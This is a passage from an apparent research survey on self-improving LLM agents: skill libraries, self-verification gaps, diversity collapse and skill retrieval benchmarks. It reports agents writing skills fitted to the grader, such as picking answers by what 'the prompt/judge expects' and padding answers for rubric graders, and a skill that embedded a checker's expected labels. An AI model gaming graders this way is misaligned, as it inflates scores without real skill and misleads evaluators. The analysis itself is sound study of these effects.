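The best measurements of lost variety come from a related kind of agent. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which a frozen model, usually Claude Opus 4.7, proposes one change after another to a machine-learning program. The loop runs each changed program and keeps the change if a score improves. Like a task proposer, the model has to keep producing new ideas, although it does not invent new tasks.

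Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%, but the text of the changes continued to vary, so a monitor that compared only the text would not have detected the decline. In one experiment, the variety of recent changes fell between rounds 30 and 300 from the equivalent of about six equally common types to about three.

The narrowing would be harmless if the model had simply settled on the changes that work. But by round 300, the loop's own score overstated the gains on independent tests by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. He and colleagues also ran a control that picked changes at random from the model's first-round proposals. Multiplying each loop's gain by the share that carried over gives rough gains on the independent tests, in percentage points:

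| Experiment | Ordinary loop | Random picks from round one | Loop with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning training | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Prompt writing | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Although the ordinary loop could react to 300 rounds of results, it barely beat random picks from the first round. The added rules favour neglected kinds of change, reject near-copies of recent changes, and undo changes when an independent test shows too little benefit. With these rules, the same frozen model gained nearly twice as much. Much of the shortfall therefore came from how the loop used the model rather than from a limit in its weights. Making the model's output more random had little effect.

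Training the proposer can also reduce variety. In the self-play system that Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) studied in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, most of the collapse in variety occurred between the first and second of five training rounds. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on arithmetic, where a proposer that kept training wrote more varied questions than the model had produced in advance.

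### The generation-verification gap

Without an outside check, the library depends on the model's ability to recognise its own successes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability by how much a judge improves a set of answers when it filters them. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers that model f generates. A judge g rates each answer, and a weight function w turns the rating into a weight, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. With f[w(û_g)] standing for the answers after this reweighting, the generation-verification gap is

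gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

When the same model generates and judges, f and g are equal. A positive gap means the accepted answers are better on average than the full set.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones. On a task that the model solves 30% of the time, the judge accepts 0.24 correct and 0.21 wrong results per attempt. About 53% of the accepted results are correct, a gap of 23 percentage points over the model's solve rate. On a task that the model solves 1% of the time, the same judge accepts 0.008 correct and 0.297 wrong results. About 2.6% of the accepted results are correct, so the agent would save about 37 faulty procedures for every working one. To make half of the saved procedures correct, the judge would have to accept fewer than 1% of the wrong attempts. A judge that works well on easy tasks can therefore fill the library with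 faulty procedures when the agent moves on to hard ones.

Song and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024, which are weak by current standards. In mathematics, the smallest models solved some problems but had almost no positive gap. The gap grew with a more capable judge and shrank with a more capable generator, whose mistakes were harder to detect. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

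A model may gain little from filtering answers by its own judgement, even when checking is much easier than solving. Checking a finished 4-by-4 sudoku puzzle only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing from filtering. The largest solved the puzzle in 8.8% of attempts, and filtering added 17 percentage points.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues retrained models on the answers the models had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The models became more likely to produce a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to produce one in many attempts, which suggests that they had lost some rare correct answers.

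This result does not carry over directly to a frozen model, which keeps its original range of answers whenever no skill is loaded. But a skill library could have a similar effect: once the stored skills lead the model to produce mostly answers that it already rates as good, its own judgement can do little to improve them further.

### Better checks

One remedy is to combine several judgements. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single rating method and 3.7 when Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three different methods.

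*Daedalus* instead tests whether a lesson helps. It keeps a lesson only if the solver, after failing, then succeeds three times in a row with the lesson in its input. This makes a useless lesson less likely to pass by luck, but it still can. Suppose the lesson has no effect and the solver's success rate stays at p. After the first failure, the solver has up to seven more chances to succeed three times in a row, so the lesson passes with probability 1 − (1 − p³)⁷. That is 17% for p = 30% and 61% for p = 50%. If a single success were enough, the figures would be 92% and 99%. The judge in *Daedalus* is also still a language model, and repeating the test does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

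An external program can judge better than a language model where the task allows it. In the banking tests, a program judges nearly every task without a language model by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. A perfect check would keep every false success out of the library, but it would not make true successes more common, so the solver and the proposer would again set the limit.

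An external score's usefulness also depends on how well it matches the real goal. The loops that He and colleagues studied ran every changed program and measured the result, yet on average only 41% of the gain carried over to tests that no part of the loop had seen. Checking against a separate test every ten rounds, and undoing changes when the gap between the two scores grew too large, raised that share to 62%.

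### Diminishing returns in Memento-Skills

*Memento-Skills* (2026) shows how these limits combine over repeated practice. Its agent uses a frozen model, Gemini-3.1-Flash, and starts with five basic skills. A judge compares each training answer with the correct one, so the agent does not have to judge correctness itself. After a wrong answer, the agent identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it. If a skill keeps failing, the agent can replace it with a new one.

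On 788 training questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 30.8% in the initial round to 54.5% three rounds later, with each increase smaller than the one before. The rate reached 66.7% in humanities but levelled off at 42.1% in engineering. The library grew to 235 skills.

The agent had already received feedback on these training questions, so the held-out scores are a better measure of general ability. On 342 new questions from the same exam, the agent scored 38.7%, compared with 17.9% for a version that could not rewrite or add skills. On GAIA, a set of varied questions that require web search and other tools, the training score rose from 65.1% to 91.6%, but the score on new questions was 66.0%, compared with 52.3% without skill changes. The GAIA test had only 65 questions, so the improvement on new questions could easily be noise. On the test, the agent did not use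 most of the skills it had developed on the GAIA training questions, because no test question was similar enough.

*Memento-Skills* explains the flattening with theory from an earlier paper, *Memento 2*. One theorem there shows that if rewards are bounded and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, repeatedly improving the agent's rule for choosing among skills converges to the best such rule. The theorem does not establish how well the frozen model will perform even with that rule.

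A second result limits the distance from the best possible performance:

sup_s |V^π*(s) − V^π_M(s)| ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × (ε_LLM(r_M) + δ_M)

The left side is the largest difference, over all situations s, between the expected total reward of the best policy and that of the agent with memory M. On the right, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The coverage radius r_M is the greatest distance between any task and its nearest stored skill. ε_LLM(r_M) is the model's error when it adapts a skill across that distance, and δ_M is the error from retrieving the wrong skill.

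More skills reduce the coverage radius, which should reduce both errors. But if the model makes mistakes even with a perfectly matching skill, ε_LLM never reaches zero, and the formula allows a permanent shortfall. The radius can also shrink very slowly, because if tasks vary along d independent dimensions, halving it takes about 2^d times as many evenly spread skills (1,024 times for ten dimensions).

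The formula is too loose to predict a ceiling. With rewards between −R_max and R_max, the difference on the left can't exceed 2R_max/(1 − γ). The formula therefore adds information only if the two errors sum to less than 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Four points on a curve are also too few to distinguish convergence from slow, continued growth.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the store

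Rising accuracy does not by itself show that an agent's stored experience caused the improvement. *Memento* kept a bank of past cases for its planner and ran five rounds on roughly 3,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the better of two retrieval methods. It also rose without the case bank, from 78.7% to 84.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the bank. The bank's advantage shrank from 1.8 points to about 1 point. But in a separate comparison on the same benchmark, the bank raised the score for matching the reference answer by 8.2 points, so the size of its benefit depended on the measure.

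Tablan and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because their agents without memory did not improve. In the first trial, Mistral Large solved between 5 and 9 of the 97 banking tasks in every condition. When it received corrections after failures, it solved 9, 18, 16 and 23 tasks in four successive trials. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, it rose from 5 to 14. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 26 to 48 with corrections. Neither model had clearly reached a plateau by the fourth trial.

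The researchers then froze the two memories built from corrections and let each model read the other's. The table shows those results alongside results from the final trial in which each model used its own memory.

| Model | No memory | Mistral Large's memory | Claude Sonnet 5's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 49.5% |

With its own memory, Mistral Large ended up about where Claude Sonnet 5 had started. The two models finished 26 points apart, and we can use the table to divide that difference roughly between model and memory. Switching from Mistral Large to Claude Sonnet 5 adds 8 points with Mistral Large's memory and 21 with Claude Sonnet 5's, an average of about 14. Switching from Mistral Large's memory to Claude Sonnet 5's adds 5 points for Mistral Large and 18 for Claude Sonnet 5, an average of about 12. So the model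 and the memory mattered about equally, and the stronger model benefited more from the better memory. The memory is not independent of the model, though, since each model wrote its own.

This division is approximate. Each condition ran once, and the agents faced the same 97 tasks in every trial. Lessons from one task did not noticeably help on the first trial of another, so the memories mainly improved performance on repeated tasks. The company that makes the memory system also ran the study.

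*Daedalus* makes a similar comparison on new tasks. Edy and colleagues built memories with three model families and gave each memory to three different models. The table shows success rates on AppWorld.

| Source of the memory | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.3% | 44.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.4 models | 60.2% | 60.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen models | 61.1% | 74.1% | 85.5% |
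| DeepSeek models | 55.7% | 59.3% | 83.6% |

The choice of model mattered more here than the choice of memory. The best and worst models differed by 24 to 29 points when they used the same memory, compared with 5 to 15 points between the best and worst memories for the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash without memory beat both of the other models with their best memories, which fits Voyager's sharp drop in performance when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote its programs. A good memory can still close much of the gap between models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from trailing DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 36 points to trailing it by 11 when both used the Qwen memory.

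## Whether agents turn experience into reusable skills

A good memory helps a frozen model solve more tasks, but a self-taught agent has to write that memory itself. It works from the record of an attempt, which contains the commands it ran, the output it saw, its mistakes and whatever finally worked. A skill should keep only the small part of this record that will matter on other tasks.

### From a record to a procedure

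Suppose an agent has to download every customer record from a web service that returns 25 records per page. There are 61 customers, so the agent requests pages 1, 2 and 3 and succeeds. It could write any of these procedures afterwards:

- "Request pages 1 to 3" is too narrow, because it misses customers as soon as there are more than 75.
- "Make sure to retrieve all the data" is too vague, because it doesn't explain how.
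- "Deliver a file with 61 rows" is fitted to one grader. It passes a check that only counts rows, even if some of the rows are duplicates.
- "Request the next page until one has fewer than 25 records" works for any number of customers.

A single success does not show which version is best. The agent needs further examples or some knowledge of how such services work.

A skill's average benefit on later tasks is roughly

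gain = a · u · (p₁ − p₀)

where a is the share of tasks that the skill fits, u is the chance that the agent uses it on such a task, and p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without it. A skill that fits 5% of tasks, gets used on 80% of those and raises success from 30% to 80% adds two percentage points overall. Narrow skills have a small a, and vague ones leave p₁ close to p₀. A skill fitted to one grader can push p₁ below p₀ when a different check applies. The formula leaves out the harm a skill does on tasks that it doesn't fit.

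### Skills written before the first attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared skills that agents wrote themselves with curated ones on 84 tasks, using seven combinations of model and harness. A program checked each result. Curated skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. Self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 points on the five combinations that supported them.

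| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| Average | 22.3% | 21.0% | 38.8% |

The agents wrote these skills before trying the task. *CoEvoSkills* (2026), which repeats the condition, describes it as writing one to five documents in a single pass, without testing or revising them. The experiment therefore measures whether a model benefits from writing down what it already knows, and is weak evidence about learning from experience.

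Some of the self-written skills were too vague, such as advice to use the pandas library for data processing with no mention of which functions to call. On manufacturing and finance tasks, the models often failed to notice that they needed specialised knowledge.

Curated skills can supply that knowledge. A later version of the benchmark has 87 tasks and covers 18 combinations of model and harness. One task asks the agent to identify flood risks from river data. The curated skill names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood risk and explains how to fit it. With the skill, success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

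The people who wrote the curated skills also had an advantage beyond subject knowledge. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that some skills specified the exact file format that the checking program inspected, or a property that it tested. An agent writing skills before its first attempt can't easily guess such details. Even with curated skills, success fell on 16 of the 84 tasks in the original version.

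The later version tested self-written skills more strictly by having one session write them, using Anthropic's skill for creating skills, and a fresh session attempt the task. With these skills, success fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while curated skills added 18 to 25 points.

Li and colleagues then read some of the attempts with extreme results. In 10 of 12 attempts with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the solver never opened or mentioned the new skills. An unread skill should leave the score unchanged, so much of the drop for these two models remains unexplained. With Claude, skill writing and task solving shared one working environment, and on one task, writing the skills used up the attempt before the solver produced anything.

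One skill that the solver did read gave the wrong unit, millimetres, for a 3D scan, and the resulting mass was off by a factor of about a thousand. The maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading, which makes this example less clear. The clearest success was a skill for repairing a web page, but it named the faulty components and listed every label that the checking program looked for, so it contained the answers to one task.

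### Skills written from one example

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SkillLearnBench* whether a skill written from one example of a task works on variants with different files or numbers. They used 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, with 100 variants in total. They kept a variant only if their test agent solved it in at most five of ten attempts without a skill, and if that agent or a stronger model could solve it with a human-written skill.

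Six models wrote skills using four methods. In the first and simplest, the model wrote its skills in one pass. In the second, it tested and revised them by itself. In the third, it could question a teacher model that had read the human-written skills. The fourth followed Anthropic's step-by-step process for creating skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted every variant with each set of skills.

| Source of the skills | Average over six writing models | Best writing model |
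|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| Revision without help | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Revision with a teacher | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Anthropic's process | 27.3% | 38.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 10.2% of the variants without skills and 74.5% with human-written skills. The highest score in the table, 38.8%, closes about 45% of that gap, but it is the best of 24 combinations of method and model, so luck probably raised it. The best method closes about a third of the gap when averaged over the models that wrote the skills.

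One-pass skills added about 20 points in Zhong and colleagues' study but nothing in SkillsBench. Part of the difference is probably that Zhong and colleagues chose tasks the agent usually failed without a skill, so it had more to gain. Skills written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than the solver, still raised success to 30.3%, so extra knowledge in the writing model is not the whole explanation.

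The model-written skills lacked important steps. A language-model judge scored them as covering 37% to 41% of the key points on average, compared with 93% for the human-written skills. The judge took its key points partly from the human-written skills, which guaranteed those a high score, but the low coverage still fits the low success rates. The model-written skills were general enough for the new variants, since agents did about as well on these as on the example from which the model had written the skill.

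Seeing more examples could also make the skills worse. In a small test with three document and scheduling tasks, the success rate was 57% with one example, 23% with three and 28% with five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model tried to cover every example and left out the details that had made the skill useful.

In the same three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued for four rounds of writing. When it revised by itself, success rose briefly and then fell sharply. When the teacher helped, success rose through the fourth round. The teacher could draw on the human-written skills, so this difference shows the value of new information more than that of repeated practice. In the main comparison, which had fewer rounds, the teacher did not help on average.

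### Changed contexts, shortcuts and combinations

Varying the numbers in a task is a mild test of reuse. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a harder one, with 30 families of six tasks in areas such as debugging, data processing and scheduling. One family involves retrieving every page from a web service. The agent learns from three tasks in each family: a standard case, a case that needs an extra step and a case that looks different but follows the same procedure. The other three test different kinds of reuse.

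- In the context test, a broader request requires the procedure without naming it.
- The shortcut test offers an easy but wrong solution that would pass a superficial check.
- The combination test requires the agent to use the procedure together with other skills.

These skills did come from experience. After a learning task, a separate model call received a summary of the attempt and the checking program's feedback, and could write or revise a skill. The harness then froze the library for the test tasks. For comparison, other agents received summaries of earlier attempts in the same family instead of skills. The table shows average success rates over ten models.

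| Test | No skills | Skills revised only after failures | Skills updated after every attempt | Summaries of earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | 37% | 41% | 42% |
| Shortcut | 44% | 38% | 41% | 45% |
| Combination | 22% | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| All test tasks | 35% | 32% | 35% | 38% |

On average, the skills added little or nothing. The largest drop was on the shortcut tests, where the skills may have led agents to repeat an earlier solution without checking whether it still applied. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the learning tasks with its finished library, its success rate was 10 points higher than without skills, but on the new tasks it was 5.6 points lower.

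Skills drafted with human oversight also lowered the test score, by 2.4 points on average, when the agent could not revise them. This result is compatible with SkillsBench because Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in these skills for the agent to fill.

The summaries did best, which suggests that the agents lost useful details when they turned attempts into skills. But they beat having no skills by only about 3 points, and the harness selected summaries from the right family, while an agent with skills also had skills from other families in its library. To test whether the skills were too short, Lei and colleagues required every update to include an extra file, such as a script or reference document. The libraries grew, but test scores did not reliably improve. Gemini 3 Flash scored 27.8% with the larger libraries, compared with 35.6% without skills.

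### Retained experience and a written library

*ContinualSkillBench* separates what an agent learns from what its skill library adds. It has five domains (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work), each with 100 tasks in a fixed order from easier to harder. Later tasks often need operations the agent has already practised. In finance, for example, the agent first looks up figures in company accounts, then computes growth rates, and eventually calculates a company's cost of capital.

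The agent works through a sequence of tasks. For each one, it sees its current skills, attempts the task and receives feedback from a grader. It can then create or revise skills. The researchers compared this agent with one that started each task with no history, using GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. The agent that worked through the sequence did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, by an average of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures use the normalised score, which leaves out tasks where either agent failed to produce a valid output. With those tasks included, the average gain was 0.071, and 13 combinations improved.

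An agent in the sequence has three advantages over one that starts afresh: its earlier work, the grader's feedback and its skill library. In a third condition, the agent kept its earlier work and the feedback but could not write skills. The researchers ran this condition with two models in three domains. These are the normalised scores.

| Model and domain | Independent tasks | Retained context and feedback | Retained context and feedback, plus skill library |
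|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Mean | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

The last two means are far too close to show that either condition is better. The library helped in three of the six combinations and hurt in the other three.

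The effect depended more consistently on the type of task. On short answers that had to match exactly, the agent with a library did better than the agent without one in five of the six combinations and tied in the other. On tasks where a program inspected the result, it did better in three, tied in two and did worse in one. On open-ended answers, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, it did worse in five of the six.

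A written skill suits tasks with strict requirements because it can list checks the agent should make every time. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one for financial questions, with checks for the unit, the order of the years, and whether the answer should be a single item or a total. On open-ended questions, an agent that follows an old template may leave out something the new question requires.

Skills can also become fitted to a grader. The finance skill recommends choosing between two possible figures partly by what "the prompt/judge expects". A medical skill written by Claude Opus 4.7 advises covering several aspects of a question because the grader may use a list of criteria. Such advice can raise the benchmark score without making the agent better at finance or medicine.

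### Learning and writing skills are different achievements

The agents did learn something. With context and feedback alone, the mean score rose by about a quarter, from 0.469 to 0.585, with no change to the weights. Some of this gain probably comes from learning about the grader. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions with an exact answer, with or without a library, and part of that increase may come from learning what form the answers should take.

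The averages support the narrower claim that written skills add nothing to retained experience. They don't show that the skills are useless by themselves, because the agent with a library also kept its earlier work and feedback. Even a perfect summary of that experience would add little while the agent still had the original.

An agent that works for years cannot fit its whole history in the model's input, so it has to look up parts of that history or rely on something shorter, such as skills. In a healthcare test with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent scored 0.617 when the harness retrieved excerpts from earlier attempts and 0.635 when it had a skill library. In SkillEvolBench, however, summaries of past attempts did better than skills. Neither difference is large, and the healthcare test covers only one domain and one model, so it remains unclear which form of memory is better once the full history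 no longer fits.

### Why GPT-4o wrote more skills and used them less

Over the 500 tasks, GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. According to the researchers, GPT-4o's library was larger but less used because the model tended to save a separate skill for each experience, while GPT-5.3-Codex combined related experiences into one procedure. One of GPT-4o's skills only filters trading data by date, which takes a line or two of code. A skill like that rarely fits a later task and saves little work when it does.

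Some of GPT-4o's skills may also have gone unused because of formatting, since the harness cannot load a skill file without a valid header. When GPT-4.1-mini rated the skills, any with an invalid format scored zero, and GPT-5.3-Codex's average rating was about 40% higher than GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o nevertheless gained 0.077 from working through the tasks in sequence, more than Claude Opus 4.7's 0.058. The researchers did not run GPT-4o without a library, but since it seldom used its skills, most of its gain probably came from retained context and feedback. The number of skills is therefore a poor measure of learning. It can even stop rising because the agent has started merging skills.

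### Poor writing or poor upkeep

Supporters of skill libraries can reply that the skills are good enough and the problem is how agents manage them. Li's survey of evolving skill libraries points out that a static library has no mechanism for deciding whether to merge, remove or re-rank old skills. According to *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), *Library Drift* examines how retrieval gets worse when a library grows without control. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a small model to manage skills for agents with frozen weights, and reports better results than with no memory or with other memory methods. It credits the improvement to learning how to manage and develop skills. However, the managing model also writes the skills by distilling experience, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from managing skills better and how much from writing better ones.

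Poor upkeep cannot explain the weakest results. In SkillsBench, each agent had only a few skills, which it had just written for its current task. It had nothing to merge or remove and no large library to search, yet the skills did not help. The skills in SkillLearnBench were also new, and they still lacked important steps. Upkeep probably matters more in longer runs such as GPT-4o's, where hundreds of narrow skills accumulated. Choosing skills is a separate difficulty. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that even curated skills help less when agents must find and select them.

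In SkillEvolBench, updating skills after every attempt, instead of only after failures, raised the average test score by 3 points. This is some evidence for both sides, because more frequent revision is a form of upkeep and also gives the agent more chances to write a better skill.

Better methods of writing skills have closed much of the gap between self-written and human-written skills on SkillsBench. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that creates skills from its own experience and tests them. The agent scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human-written ones, so its own skills helped about half as much as human-written ones. For the ordinary coding agents Codex and Claude Code, the shares were about 21% and 13%.

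Skills optimised automatically by *Skill∞* (2026) reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for plain self-written ones. The benchmark's tasks changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. The result shows that automatic methods can write better instructions than people for a given task. It is weaker evidence that an agent's skills will carry over to new tasks, because *Skill∞* describes the knowledge in its skills as task-specific.

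A stronger model can also write skills for a weaker one. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote skills based on its own verified attempts, and these skills raised the success rate of GPT-6 Luna at its lowest effort setting from 13.1% to 21.6% on a set of banking tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.2%, so the skills closed about a fifth of the gap between the two models. When an agent learns alone, the quality of its skills depends on what its own model can extract from its attempts and feedback.

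## Finding the right skill in a large library

A well-written skill helps only if it reaches the model when a task calls for it and the model then follows it. In a large library this can go wrong in three ways:

- The search does not retrieve the skill, so the model never sees it.
- The model sees the skill's name and description but does not open the file.
- The model opens the file but ignores or misapplies the instructions.

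The harness determines which of these failures can happen. Voyager gave GPT-4 the full code of the top five programs from its search, so GPT-4 never saw a useful program that ranked sixth, but it didn't have to choose which programs to open. With skill files, the model chooses from the whole library and may not open the right skill. A harness that first narrows the library and then lets the model choose can fail in all three ways.

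The usual measure is recall, the share of a task's required skills that the agent finds. Selected recall counts the skills the agent picks from a list, and loaded recall counts those whose files it opens. Researchers add distractors, skills irrelevant to the task, to see how recall depends on library size.

### Picking a skill from a list

The simplest experiments ask a model only to choose a skill. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a task and a list of 5 to 200 skill descriptions, and asked for the label of the best match. The synthetic skills covered 40 categories, such as debugging code or translating text, with five versions per category that differed in how specific they were.

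Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Li fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was 92 and γ was 1.72. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, they were 84 and 1.56. Li also proposes subtracting a penalty for similar skills, but the fitted curve leaves it out.

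Li describes the result as a phase transition, meaning that accuracy holds steady up to a critical size and then collapses. The fitted curve looks more gradual than that. It also comes close to what one would expect from a model that always finds the right category but then guesses among the versions of that skill in the library:

| Skills in library | Fitted accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Right category, then a guess |
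|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The models did somewhat better than guessing in the smaller libraries, so they could tell some versions apart. But much of the decline may come from near-duplicates filling up the list, and picking the wrong version of the right skill might do little harm in practice.

Another of Li's experiments supports this reading. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 skills were instead ten pairs of similar ones, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With two similar competitors for each of ten skills, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing within each group of three. Li describes the competitors as doing different jobs, such as averaging numbers instead of adding them, but the examples in the appendix include "Calculate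 Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", which all do the same job. Some of the recorded errors would therefore not have changed the result of a task.

The amount of text mattered much less. Li added instructions of about 30, 100 or 300 tokens (word fragments) to each skill in the list, and the accuracy curves largely overlapped.

### Skills that agents see but don't open

In normal use, an agent has to choose skills while it is also reading files, running commands and trying to finish the task. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this with 82 tasks from SkillsBench. The library always contained the task's one to seven curated skills. They added up to 1,000 distractors from a pool of more than 20,000 skills downloaded from a public skill market. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted each task three times at each library size,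 and a program checked the results. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Distractors | Loaded recall | Runs that opened no skill | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Even with 1,000 distractors, only about 7% of runs opened a wrong skill, and about half of those picked one similar to a skill they needed, such as "pdf-reader" in place of "pdf". Recall fell mostly because agents opened fewer skills or none. This also happened on tasks that needed just one skill, where loaded recall fell from 91.9% to 38.0%.

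Liu and colleagues point out that task success fell less sharply than recall, because a strong agent can sometimes solve a task without the missing skill. The difference is clearest with 100 distractors, where Pass@3 hardly changed. But the models solved 29.2% of the tasks with no skills, so only success above that level can come from the library. Measured this way, 1,000 distractors cut the benefit of the skills from 22 percentage points to 9, a 58% loss that is close to the 63% loss in recall.

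The researchers also ran three proprietary models on 37 of the tasks. With 1,000 distractors, loaded recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only one fewer task than before, while GPT-5.4 solved four fewer.

The agents could recognise most of the skills they failed to open. When Liu and colleagues gave the three open-weight models the same list and asked them only to choose up to five skills, the models selected 73.9% of the needed skills with 1,000 distractors present. GLM-5 selected 82.5%, but opened just 20.9% while working on the tasks. Library size still affected selection, since the models selected 98.4% of the needed skills without distractors.

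### Why agents overlook skills they can recognise

A list of 1,000 descriptions is long, and long inputs can distract a model whatever they contain. To test whether length explained the drop in recall, Liu and colleagues replaced each distractor's name, description and file location with placeholder text of about the same length in ten of the tasks. Loaded recall was 18.6% with the original distractors, 63.9% with the placeholders and 73.5% with no distractors. Removing the meaning while keeping the length recovered more than four fifths of the loss.

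The descriptions mattered most. Hiding only the descriptions raised recall to 63.3%, compared with 43.7% for hiding only the names, although both figures come from a single run of each task. A few readable entries also stand out among a thousand placeholders, which is a weakness of the design. The experiment is good evidence that length isn't the main cause, but it doesn't show exactly how the descriptions interfere.

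Liu and colleagues suggest that a description works like a conditional instruction ("load this skill when the task involves X"), so an agent with 1,000 skills has to keep track of 1,000 possible instructions while it works. When they told agents to plan their skill use before starting, loaded recall rose from 18.6% to 44.6%. But the agents named only 39.9% of the needed skills in their plans, compared with 70.6% when the models only had to select skills. Some agents also didn't follow their plans. On a cruise-control task, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills, opened only one, and failed the task.

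*More Skills, Worse Agents?* agrees that longer input is not the main problem but explains the errors differently. It divides the drop in success into "skill shadowing", where a larger library leads the agent to select wrong skills more often, and "context overhead", where the agent selects correctly but performs worse with a longer prompt. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, reports that the experiment covered 38 task-model combinations in which every skill had raised the success rate by at least 4 points, and that expanding the library to 202 skills lowered success by 21 points. Selection accounted for 14 of those points (95% interval 6 to 26) and context for 7 (−13 to 25).

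Longer prompts cannot yet be ruled out as a cause, because the interval for context includes effects larger than the estimate for selection. The review also notes that the 21-point drop is not typical of skill libraries, because the researchers chose cases where the skills had helped. Wrong choices may have been more common than in Liu and colleagues' study because a library with many skills on related subjects offers many plausible wrong choices, whereas a random skill from a public market rarely resembles the right one.

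### Narrowing the library before the task starts

If choosing and working interfere with each other, the harness can separate them. In preselection, a first step picks a few skills, and the agent then works with only those in view. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, each with a limit of five skills:

- A language model reads the whole list and chooses.
- An embedding search returns the five descriptions closest to the task, much as in Voyager.
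- A hybrid method has a language model write several search queries, runs an embedding search for each, and lets a language model choose from the combined results.

| Method | Loaded recall, 1,000 distractors | Pass@3, 1,000 distractors | Loaded recall, 10,000 distractors | Pass@3, 10,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preselection | 27.4% | 38.6% | not run | not run |
| Language model | 62.0% | 51.6% | not run | not run |
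| Embedding search | 58.6% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 41.5% |
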